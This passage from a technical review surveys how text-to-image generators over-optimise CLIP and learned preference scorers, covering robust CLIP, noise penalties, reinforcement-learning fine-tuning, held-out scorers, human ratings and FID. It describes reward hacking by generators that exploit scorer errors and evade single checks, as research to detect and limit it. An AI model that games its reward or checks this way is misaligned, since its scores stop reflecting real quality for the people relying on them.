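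They then replaced ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG in CLIPDraw and made drawings for 100 prompts. They checked the results with a larger CLIP model that had not been used to make the drawings. This model scored each drawing and picked the most likely prompt from the 100.

| Scorer used for drawing | Altered copies used | Score from the larger CLIP | Right prompt picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 0.18 | 1% |
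| CLIPAG | No | 0.26 | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 0.32 | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 0.32 | 72% |

Picking at random would also give 1%, so another CLIP model did no better than chance at matching prompts to the drawings made with ordinary CLIP and no altered copies, even though those drawings had scored well with the model that guided them. Retraining the scorer helped a good deal, but averaging over altered copies helped more. With the copies, CLIPAG added little by this measure, although it raised the rate at which a second check model picked the right prompt from 31% to 52%.

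CLIPAG can also produce pictures from pixels alone. It starts from blurry coloured blobs chosen to match the text and runs 1,000 steps on altered copies. Over 30,000 COCO captions, this gave an FID of 42.3. On 100 captions, the pixel images averaged 0.37 when scored with the larger CLIP, compared with 0.33 for VQGAN guided by ordinary CLIP and 0.34 for VQGAN guided by CLIPAG. Removing the generator therefore did not lower the match with the text when the scorer was robust.

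Ganz and Elad report that CLIPAG still often produces cartoonish images rather than realistic ones, which they think may account for the weak FID. The images also sometimes contain words from the prompt, such as "fiesta".

### The same search with two scorers

CLIPAG's pixel images depended partly on the starting blobs and the altered copies. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) removed both in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Their program uses no generator. It starts from a grey image with a little noise and changes the pixels for 500 steps to raise the score. The target is either a text or the vector of a real picture. The search produces only noise with ordinary CLIP, but it produces recognisable subjects with a robust CLIP. When the target is a picture, the search with a robust CLIP also recovers the colours and layout.

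They made the robust scorers in two ways, both allowing each pixel value to change by up to 4/255. One method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to name the ImageNet category of the worst altered image. The other, FARE, needs no labels. It minimises

max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ is the new one. The worst altered image should get nearly the same vector that the original encoder gives the clean image. This keeps the new encoder compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

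Croce and colleagues also reconstructed 100 COCO pictures from their vectors and measured how similar each reconstruction was to its original. For this they used networks including DINO, which was trained on images without captions. All the figures are cosines between two image vectors, so they tend to be higher than CLIP scores for an image and a text.

| Scorer used for the reconstruction | Ordinary CLIP as judge | Robust CLIP (FARE) as judge | DINO as judge |
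|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

This is the clearest evidence that the scorer is at fault. Ordinary CLIP scores noise at 0.99 and a recognisable copy of the picture at only 0.70, so even a perfect search for the highest score would select the noise over the copy. DINO scores the copy higher, as a person would.

When Croce and colleagues changed the search to average over 32 altered views, ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable images from text. The robust versions still produced better images, with much less fine-grained noise.

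### What robustness costs and how far it reaches

Robust training made CLIP worse at its original job. For CLIP with a ConvNeXt image encoder, Croce and colleagues report the following:

| Test | Ordinary | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 71.8% | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| Average accuracy on 13 other datasets | 71.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| Agreement with people on which image is more similar | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
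| The same agreement under attack | 0.0% | 74.3% | 81.9% |

The gain in agreement with people is surprising, because robust training usually lowers performance on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training shifts the scorer towards features that are meaningful to people. But the test compares images with other images, so it doesn't show that a robust CLIP is better at judging whether an image matches a text. It may be worse at this, since it is less accurate at naming what is in a picture.

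The protection is also limited to short distances. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 6, and Ganz and Elad trained against changes of only 1.5. The search from a grey image could travel up to 100. The recognisable images it found were therefore far outside the region that training covered. The gradients stayed useful there in practice, but training did not guarantee this.

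Even within that region, the protection is partial. Under attack, the FARE model's ImageNet accuracy is 42% when each pixel value can change by 2/255 and 23% at 4/255, the limit it was trained for. Large enough changes reduce the agreement with people to zero. Part of that fall is legitimate, because a large change can make the picture show something else. The cartoons and spelled-out words from CLIPAG are better evidence of errors after large changes, since people can see that the wrong thing received a high score.

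In latent optimisation, a robust scorer should remove the easiest errors, such as the slight colour change that made Liu and colleagues' dog score as a cat. But turning the dog into an actual cat changes pixel values by far more than 4/255, and adversarial training gives no guarantee about the scores of the images in between.

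## Evidence from diffusion models: optimising the starting noise or the weights

Diffusion models have largely replaced the GANs and VQGAN decoders of 2021. Their pictures are far more realistic, but over-optimisation still happens, both when a program adjusts the starting noise of a single picture and when engineers train the generator's weights to raise its scores. Bad training spoils every image the generator makes afterwards, not just one.

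Most of this work replaces the plain CLIP score with scorers trained on human judgements. The Aesthetic Score comes from a small network that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts how people would rate the image's looks. It does not use the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. ImageReward was trained on similar data but builds on BLIP, a different image–text model.

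### Adjusting the noise behind one picture

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, apply latent optimisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their version removes noise over 50 steps and also adds a little fresh noise at each step. They treat the starting noise and all the additions as one long code z, and use gradient ascent to maximise

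r(M(z))

where M is the whole 50-step process and r is the score. The optimiser has about fifty times as many numbers to adjust as it would with the starting noise alone, and the score rises faster.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two problems. Sometimes the scorer has a shortcut, and the high-scoring image still looks like the generator's normal output, as the dog did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. At other times, the generator would not normally make the optimised image. Tang and colleagues call this second problem *out-of-distribution reward hacking* and try to prevent only this one.

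They demonstrate it with a toy diffusion model that places points on a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the origin. The score peaks at (1.4, 1.4), almost 2 from the origin. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had left the ring. A perfect generator would have kept the points on the ring for any code, and the score was a simple formula with no hidden errors, so the failure came from the generator alone.

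The same thing happens in 3D. *InpaintSLat* (2026) fills in missing parts of objects by optimising the starting noise to reproduce the known part. The known part comes out right, but the new part becomes more distorted as the number of steps grows. The objective only measures how well the known part is reproduced, so errors in a quality scorer can't explain the distortion.

Tang and colleagues used the prompt "black duck" with average pixel brightness as the score. After 50 steps, the duck was white. A white duck is an ordinary picture for Stable Diffusion, so the image lost more of its match with the prompt than of its realism.

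### A penalty on unlikely noise

Tang and colleagues blame noise that the prior almost never produces. Their remedy is a penalty that estimates how unlikely the noise is:

1. The program cuts the code into m short pieces of k numbers each. They use k = 2.
2. It averages the pieces. For Gaussian noise the average is close to zero, and the probability that its length exceeds M is at most p₁ = 2 exp(−mM²/2k).
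3. It computes a similar bound, p₂, for how far the covariance of the pieces is from that of Gaussian noise.
4. It shuffles the numbers and repeats the tests, because Gaussian noise has the same statistics in any order.

The optimiser then maximises

r(M(z)) + γ · E[ log p₁ + log p₂ ]

where E is the average over random shuffles and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

This can detect unlikely noise even when its length is normal. Adding 0.07 to each number in a code of 16,384 numbers raises its typical length from 128 to only about 128.3, well within the usual variation. But the average of the pieces then has a length of about 0.1, and by the bound, the chance of an average at least that long is less than 4 in a billion.

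They tested the penalty on black animals optimised for brightness and white animals optimised for darkness, using 1,000 random starts. The penalty slightly slowed the rise in score, but the images matched their prompts better, as measured by CLIP and a second image–text model. In sample pairs with nearly the same brightness or darkness, the animals made without the penalty were more likely to have the wrong colour.

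The penalty mattered less when the target was the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 or PickScore. With these targets, the noise became unlikely more slowly even without the penalty. But when the target was the Aesthetic Score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling.

### ReNO and the length of the noise

Backpropagating through 50 denoising steps is slow and can be unstable. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using generators trained to produce an image in one step. Fifty rounds of optimisation then take 20 to 50 seconds, while earlier methods took 10 to 40 minutes per image.

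To keep the noise ε close to the prior, they add a term that depends only on its length:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of entries. K is highest when ‖ε‖² = d − 1, so it pulls the noise towards the shell where Gaussian draws lie. With 16,384 entries, K peaks at a length of about 128, and a length 2 above or below that lowers K by about 4. But K depends only on length, so it is the same everywhere on the shell. Adding 0.07 to every entry lowers K by only about 0.1, though Tang and colleagues' test would easily detect the change.

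Eyring and colleagues also limit the number of steps and combine four scorers: HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. They write that finding the best possible noise is "actually not desirable", because it would exploit the scorers. One of their comparisons includes images optimised for CLIP alone. They used 50 prompts for each kind of detail, and a separate model checked whether the images got the details right.

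| Target (generator: SD-Turbo) | CLIP score | Colours | Shapes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.8 |
| CLIP alone | 0.483 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| All four scorers | 0.437 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 |

The images optimised for CLIP alone have the highest CLIP scores but get fewer details right than those optimised for all four scorers. In a larger test, optimising for CLIP alone also lowered the Aesthetic Score, from 5.65 to 5.48. CLIP had become a less reliable guide, but after fifty steps the images still matched their prompts better than they had at the start. The comparison may slightly favour the images optimised for all four scorers, because one of those scorers, ImageReward, is a version of BLIP, as is the model that checked the details.

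Optimisation also made the images from different starting noises more varied. Eyring and colleagues suggest that optimisation adds structure to the noise and moves its mean away from zero. If so, the noise drifts in a way that doesn't affect a penalty on its length.

### Noise that contains a pattern

Noise can have the right length and still contain a pattern, even a visible letter "A", so Hwang and Sung (2026) object to length penalties in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*. They also object to penalties in general, because a large gain in score can outweigh the penalty and leave the noise non-Gaussian. An earlier paper from the same group, *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), uses a penalty that covers patterns as well as length, but states that a low value of this penalty doesn't guarantee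 Gaussian noise.

Hwang and Sung change the gradient instead of adding a penalty. A Fourier transform describes the noise as a sum of waves, and in Gaussian noise no frequency is much stronger than the others. At each step, their method transforms the gradient, divides the frequencies into blocks of 16, and adjusts every block to the overall strength it would have in Gaussian noise. It then transforms the gradient back and updates the noise with it. In the experiments, it also adjusts the noise itself in the same way. This adjustment hardly changes ordinary noise. Over a million random draws, the lowest cosine similarity between a draw and its adjusted version was 0.988.

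The experiment compared methods on a one-step version of FLUX, a recent image model, using 200 optimisation steps with the Aesthetic Score as the target. The reported results are ones where PickScore, a held-out scorer, did not get noticeably worse.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.219 |
| Length penalty (Eyring and colleagues) | 7.06 | 0.219 |
| Mean and covariance penalty (Tang and colleagues) | 7.02 | 0.218 |
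| Earlier Fourier penalty | 7.13 | 0.220 |
| Adjusted gradient (Hwang and Sung) | 8.91 | 0.220 |

A gain of almost 3 points without a loss in PickScore is impressive and suggests that much of the earlier damage came from abnormal noise. However, PickScore didn't rise either, so by that measure the images were no better. PickScore and the Aesthetic Score are also both built on CLIP, so they may share some errors.

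### Constraining the images instead

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that no penalty on the noise can be enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. This argument does not fully apply to Tang and colleagues' penalty, which depends on how unlikely the noise is, not on how far it has moved.

The experiments are more persuasive. When Zhai and colleagues ran Tang and colleagues' method on the prompt "generate an image of a fly", with the Aesthetic Score as the target, the image did not show a fly. With darkness as the target, the images turned almost black, and in one case a white cat from the prompt disappeared. Zhai and colleagues also used CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images, to compare the optimised images with 900 ordinary images from the same generator. The distance was 0.281 for Tang and colleagues' method and 0.063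 for MIRA.

MIRA penalises the difference between the distributions of images from the optimised noise and from the original noise. That difference is too hard to compute, so MIRA estimates it from the denoising network's outputs during the two runs. Its images score lower on the target, but people preferred them in about 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Searching through random noise

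A program can also try many random noises and keep the best image. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this with FLUX on 200 varied prompts, generating up to about 96 images per prompt. A language model that takes images as input also graded the selected images from 0 to 100.

| Image chosen by | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | Grade |
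|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| Average rank on three scorers | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.2 |

These CLIP scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 2.5, so the search on CLIP raised the cosine from about 0.28 to 0.33. Choosing by either CLIP or the Aesthetic Score lowered the other score, which Ma and colleagues call "verifier hacking". But the losses were only 2 or 3%, and the independent grade rose in both cases.

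Ma and colleagues explain that selection leaves the generator as it is, so every candidate is an image it would normally make. The search can still reduce variety. When they generated images of ImageNet categories and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently, the selected images became increasingly alike as the search grew.

They also tried two more local searches, which make small changes to the noise or restart the denoising partway through. These picked up the scorer's biases more slowly but also gained less. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) points out that such a search could be used deliberately to find a scorer's weaknesses and train a better one.

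### Training the weights, with a penalty for leaving the original model

Training the weights changes the whole distribution of images. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes images, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. To limit the drift, engineers often subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the original. If training found the exact optimum, the result would be

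p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

where p₀ is the original distribution, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025) uses this formula to explain what the penalty can and can't do. If the original model made two images equally often, the ratio of their new probabilities depends only on their scores, so a scorer that ranks them wrongly makes the worse one more common.

The penalty works much better against rare errors than common ones, as a made-up example shows. One image is as common as a good picture but mistakenly scores 0.1 higher. Another is a million times rarer and mistakenly scores 0.3 higher.

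| Penalty strength β | Common error, relative to the good picture | Rare error, relative to the good picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 times as frequent | 0.0004 times as frequent |
| 0.02 | 148 times as frequent | 3.3 times as frequent |

A strong penalty almost eliminates the rare error, but the common one persists. *GARDO* therefore proposes a selective penalty instead of one applied equally to all images.

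*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty mainly slows training. Runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar scores. Faults also appeared without a learned aesthetic model. Training only on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects are present, often produced simplified scenes with no background.

### One generator trained on four rewards

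The most systematic study of these faults is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens and is not a diffusion model, so the results also show that the problem is not specific to diffusion. The four rewards were:

- HPS, for human preference
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
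- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on GDino or ORM raised that reward but lowered the human preference and aesthetic scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but made the images match their prompts less closely. The other scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so the plots stop there. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains.

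The HPS reward led to vivid, over-saturated colours, while the GDino and ORM rewards led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. All four rewards produced distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why training didn't remove these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. A scorer's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the clean image higher, with ties counting as half.

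| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. HPS is therefore no better than guessing at spotting these flaws, and the Aesthetic Score appears to be slightly worse. Training on such a scorer does not reward the generator for drawing hands and rackets correctly.

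For ArtifactReward, their own remedy, Hong and colleagues ask an existing vision-language model whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)). They used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question, without retraining the model, until the answers best separated about 200 clean and flawed examples. If those examples overlap with the 202 pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

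Adding ArtifactReward to training made the images more realistic on WISE, a benchmark that rates realism separately from the match with the prompt.

| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.355 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 |

The middle column shows that every reward raised realism on this benchmark above the starting model's level, even without ArtifactReward. Janus-Pro-1B starts from a low level, so its average picture could improve while some pictures acquired new distortions. The evidence that training did harm comes instead from the training curves and the sample images.

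ArtifactReward is also a learned scorer, and it scored the flawed image higher in 39 pairs. Training against it for long enough would probably produce artifacts it doesn't detect, much as Freiberger and colleagues' search found new images after they retrained CLIP to reject the old ones.

### Rival explanations and remedies

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put less blame on the scorer and suggested two faults in the training method. First, it scores only the finished image and ignores the denoising steps. Their method, TDPO, therefore trains a small critic network to estimate a reward for every step. Second, the critic can overfit to what it sees early in training. They found that the critic's inactive neurons limited over-optimisation while its active ones made it worse. This is surprising because other research treats inactive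 neurons as a defect. The full version, TDPO-R, periodically resets the active neurons.

A later comparison casts doubt on whether rewarding every step is a sufficient remedy. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the Aesthetic Score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the images. The comparison reports no FID for the original model, so that model's images were probably the reference.

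| Method | Aesthetic Score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 6.00 | 95.2 |
| DPOK, with a KL penalty | 5.96 | 63.3 |
| TDPO, without the resets | 6.07 | 101.4 |
| Yan and colleagues | 5.97 | 49.4 |

TDPO has the worst FID, though resetting the neurons might have helped. DPOK has a much better FID than DDPO at almost the same score, which seems to conflict with the finding that a KL penalty only slows training. But the two methods differ in other ways, and FID measures change in the images as a whole, so it could improve while the typical faults remain.

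Yan and colleagues' own method changes the reward during denoising. While the image is mostly noise, the method rewards moving away from that noise. Once a structure has formed, the reward is the preference score plus a bonus for exploring. At the end, when only details can change, the reward is higher for staying close to what the original model would have produced. Some over-optimisation still appears late in training, after the Aesthetic Score passes about 7.

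*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* attributes over-optimisation to using one target for all prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, but the usual loss subtracts the score from the same constant C for every prompt. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so training keeps pushing the score up even for prompts where the generator has already made its best realistic image.

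The remedy is to set a separate target for each prompt:

1. The generator makes a batch of images for the prompt, and several scorers rate them.
2. The program keeps the images that no other image in the batch beats overall. An image beats another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that remain form the *Pareto frontier*.
3. Training moves the scores of the other images towards this frontier, using optimal transport, a method for matching one set of points to another at the lowest total cost.

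If the program computes the frontier before training, the target consists of scores that the original generator has reached, which gives training some of the safety of random search.

The paper also blames weak scorers. CLIP predicted people's choices between two images only 60.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 87.6% and 88.5% for two newer scorers, ICT and HP. Training on CLIP alone had the following effects:

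| Change from the original model | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose with almost no downside. In the last hundred steps, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point, while HP fell by more than three. An engineer watching only the CLIP score would not have noticed the decline. In the full method, a vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse, removes the scorer responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint.

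With the full method, 48% of images scored higher than the original model's on two scorers at once, 11 percentage points more than with the best rival method. Only 17% scored higher on four at once, so improving an image by every measure remains difficult.

### How quickly each kind of search drifts

Gradient methods raise the score fastest. Tang and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which takes about two seconds to make an ordinary image.

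| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 |
| Best of many random samples | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 |
| Gradient on the noise | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 |
| Reinforcement learning (DDPO) | about 56 hours, once | 7.18 |
| Gradient on the weights (AlignProp) | about 12 hours, once | 8.94 |

A method that raises the score faster doesn't necessarily do more damage at a given score. Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimisation than updating the weights with the scorer's gradient, but needs more samples. Reinforcement learning can still collapse, as it did in Hong and colleagues' HPS run. Hwang and Sung's results suggest that constraints matter too, since their gradient method reached a score of 8.91 while PickScore held steady.

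Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with random sampling and with Tang and colleagues' gradient method, using GPT-4o to judge realism, the match with the prompt and the target together. When the target was the Aesthetic Score, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to the best of 50 random samples 62% of the time and to the gradient method 80% of the time. This suggests that random sampling gave better pictures than the gradient method, even though it usually reaches lower scores. The order reversed when the target was darkness, with GPT-4o preferring MIRA to random sampling 90% of the time and to the gradient method 64% of the time. Fifty ordinary samples of a white animal are unlikely to include a very dark picture. A gradient helps most when the generator rarely makes the desired image, but the generator and the scorer are also least reliable on such images.

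## How the drift is detected and measured

A rising CLIP score is no evidence that a run is going well, because the optimiser raises the score at every step, whether the step improves the picture or exploits an error in CLIP. A very high score can be a warning, since real photographs rarely get above 0.4. But if the prompt asks for a cat, a score of 0.30 could belong to a good picture of a cat or to a picture of a dog that CLIP scores as a cat. Scoring the image again with CLIP doesn't help, because it returns the same number.

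Machine learning engineers usually detect overfitting by testing on fresh data. Here the fault lies in CLIP's scoring, so the images need to be evaluated in a different way. The evaluation can use another network, a person, or some property of the image or its latent code that wasn't part of the optimisation objective.

### Held-out scorers on COCO captions

Liu and colleagues tested FuseDream on 30,000 COCO captions using R-precision. A network scores each generated image against 100 captions, the right one and 99 random ones. R-precision is the percentage of images for which the right caption ranks first, so guessing would give 1%. It depends only on the ranking, so it works with networks whose scores are on different scales. The researchers calculated it once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval network.

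| Images | R-precision, CLIP | R-precision, retrieval network | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 6.1 | 34.9 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% | 66.5 | 13.3 |
| FuseDream | 96.4% | 65.6% | 21.2 | 34.3 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% | 27.3 | 32.3 |

CLIP ranks Big Sleep's images as better matches for their captions than real photographs, but the retrieval network ranks them far below the photographs. Big Sleep had optimised the CLIP score, so only the retrieval network was a held-out scorer.

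DM-GAN, a GAN trained on COCO, shows the opposite pattern. It was trained to score well with this same retrieval network, and it scores higher than real photographs on that measure but well below them on CLIP. A fair comparison would ignore the score each system was optimised for, which is the retrieval column for DM-GAN and the CLIP column for Big Sleep and FuseDream.

FuseDream does well on that reading, because its 65.6% with the retrieval network is close to the figure for real photographs. So most of its images probably show what the caption describes. Big Sleep and FuseDream both use BigGAN, so the difference between them comes mainly from how they search.

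Big Sleep's 28.8% may still be too low, because the retrieval network may fail on dreamlike pictures that a person could recognise. The poor FID confirms that the images don't resemble photographs, but FID doesn't measure whether they match their captions.

The Inception score is high when the Inception classifier, trained on ImageNet, assigns each image to a category with high confidence and the set covers many categories. It involves no comparison with real images. FuseDream's generator, BigGAN, was also trained on ImageNet, which probably raises FuseDream's Inception score.

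### How independent two CLIP models are

Engineers often use a second version of CLIP as the held-out scorer. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) did this for 3D objects. At each step, the method renders the object from a random direction and adjusts a small neural network, which gives the colour and density at every point in space, to raise the CLIP score of that view. Without further constraints, it produced artifacts such as half-transparent blobs floating near the camera, which scored well under CLIP but looked wrong to people.

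The most useful experiment there used three scorers to make objects for 153 captions, then used each one to score all the objects. Two were versions of CLIP, B/32 and B/16. The third, LiT, had the same kind of training on a different, larger collection of images.

| Scorer used to make the object | Judge: CLIP B/32 | Judge: CLIP B/16 | Judge: LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
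| CLIP B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Every scorer ranks the objects optimised against it above real photographs, even when those objects are rendered from a camera height that the optimisation never used. Testing from a new view therefore can't replace testing with a scorer that wasn't used in the optimisation.

The three scoring models do about equally well on real photographs, but their scores for the generated objects differ widely. Objects made with CLIP B/16 score 59.8% with the other CLIP model and only 35.6% with LiT, which suggests that the two CLIP models share errors that LiT doesn't have. However, LiT may simply score rough 3D shapes more strictly.

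The comparison is fairer when the scoring model stays fixed and only the model used to make the objects changes. When CLIP B/16 does the scoring, objects made with the other CLIP model score 74.2% and those made with LiT score 66.7%, even though LiT's had the most detailed shapes and textures. When CLIP B/32 does the scoring, the CLIP and LiT objects score level. The paper suggests that LiT's objects may have gained no advantage there because both CLIP models learned from the same data. A second CLIP model is therefore, at best, a partly independent check.

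A simple model shows what this costs. Write the two scores as

s₁ = q + c + e₁

s₂ = q + c + e₂

where q is the quality, c is an error that both scorers make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors peculiar to each. Suppose all the parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for s₁ then divides the gain equally between q, c and e₁. If s₁ rises by 0.12, s₂ rises by 0.08, but the quality rises by only 0.04. The held-out scorer has removed the private error and left the shared one.

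Errors specific to one CLIP model can be large enough to make checking with a second worthwhile. When Ganz and Elad made drawings with ordinary CLIP and no altered copies of them, a larger CLIP did no better than chance at matching the drawings to their prompts. A second CLIP is therefore good at catching fragile errors, but not the faint predictive patterns that similar networks share.

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) sensibly don't count a measure as held out if it relies on a network used in training, or on a close relative of one. They exclude DINOv2 when checking training that used the earlier DINO. But they accept a CLIP-style network to check training that used OpenAI's CLIP, because that network learned from different data and was further trained on people's judgements of similarity.

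### Faults that a held-out scorer misses

An independent scorer is useful only if it is sensitive to the fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, two image-quality scorers, MANIQA and DeQA, were tested on pairs of clean and flawed images and preferred the clean one only 39% and 51% of the time. Neither would help an engineer looking for misshapen hands. A held-out scorer is worth testing on a few dozen known failures before anyone relies on it.

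Scorers that rate one image at a time also can't detect a loss of variety. Passaro and colleagues examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that other researchers had trained on GenEval, the benchmark that tests whether images show the requested objects.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| ImageReward (held out) | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| PickScore (held out) | 0.872 | 0.883 |
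| Variety among images for one prompt | 0.302 | 0.155 |

Scores from both held-out scorers improved while the variety of the images halved. Variety here is the average cosine distance between pairs of images, with 64 images generated per prompt and each turned into a vector by a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Preference scores are reported but not used to detect reward hacking, since a model could make nearly the same picture every time and still score well.

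### Human judgement

Having people judge the images avoids errors that networks share. *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI's paper on an early text-to-image diffusion model, has the best-known example of human judgement overriding CLIP scores. The paper compares two ways of steering denoising towards a caption.

CLIP guidance shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the CLIP score. The gradient acts on the image as it forms, not on the starting noise, but the scorer is being optimised either way. Classifier-free guidance needs no scorer. At each step the generator predicts the noise ε once with the caption c and once with no caption (∅), and the program exaggerates the difference:

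ε̂ = ε(∅) + w · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

where w, the guidance scale, is greater than 1.

Stronger guidance of either kind raised the CLIP score but worsened FID. CLIP guidance appeared to offer the better trade-off because it could raise the CLIP score much further. The researchers suspected that it was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than matching the prompts better.

The researchers showed people pairs of images and asked which was more photorealistic or which fitted the caption better, with ties allowed. They first used these human judgments to find the best guidance scale for each method, then compared the methods at those settings. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where only the differences matter.

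| Method | Match with the caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons for realism and 62% for caption match. CLIP guidance had nevertheless received the higher CLIP score, which is supposed to measure caption match.

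CLIP-guided images would beat unguided ones about 69% of the time on matching the caption, but only 52% of the time on realism. Part of the rise in CLIP score was a real improvement, and part was error. The result fits the hypothesis about adversarial examples but doesn't prove it, because the ratings would be the same if CLIP had a general bias towards some look that its guidance produces.

The main drawback of human judgement is that asking a panel about every step of every run would be too expensive, so people usually judge only the finished images. What they notice also depends on the question. People asked only whether an image looks real would not have caught Liu and colleagues' dog, and people asked only whether it matches its caption would miss many smears and textures.

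### What FID computes

FID compares two sets of images, usually a generated set and a real one. The Inception network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The program then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set's features, and calculates

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½ )

with r for the real set and g for the generated one. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. FID therefore rises if the generated images look different on average, and also if they vary too little or too much.

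A single image has no spread, so FID can't be calculated for it. Even a few hundred images are too few, because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated synthetic images from real ones only with more than 2,000 samples. The usual number is 50,000. Latent optimisation is slow at that scale. FuseDream takes about three minutes per picture, so even 30,000 pictures would take two months on one graphics card.

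FID against COCO is also misleading for a set of images from one prompt. Pictures of a sunset will have a very poor FID however good they are, because COCO isn't all sunsets. Passaro and colleagues instead compare 64 images from the trained model with 64 from the original model, using the same prompt and starting noises. The resulting distances measure how far training has moved the images for that prompt. They are far larger than normal FID values and are only meaningful when compared with each other.

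### How FID can be gamed

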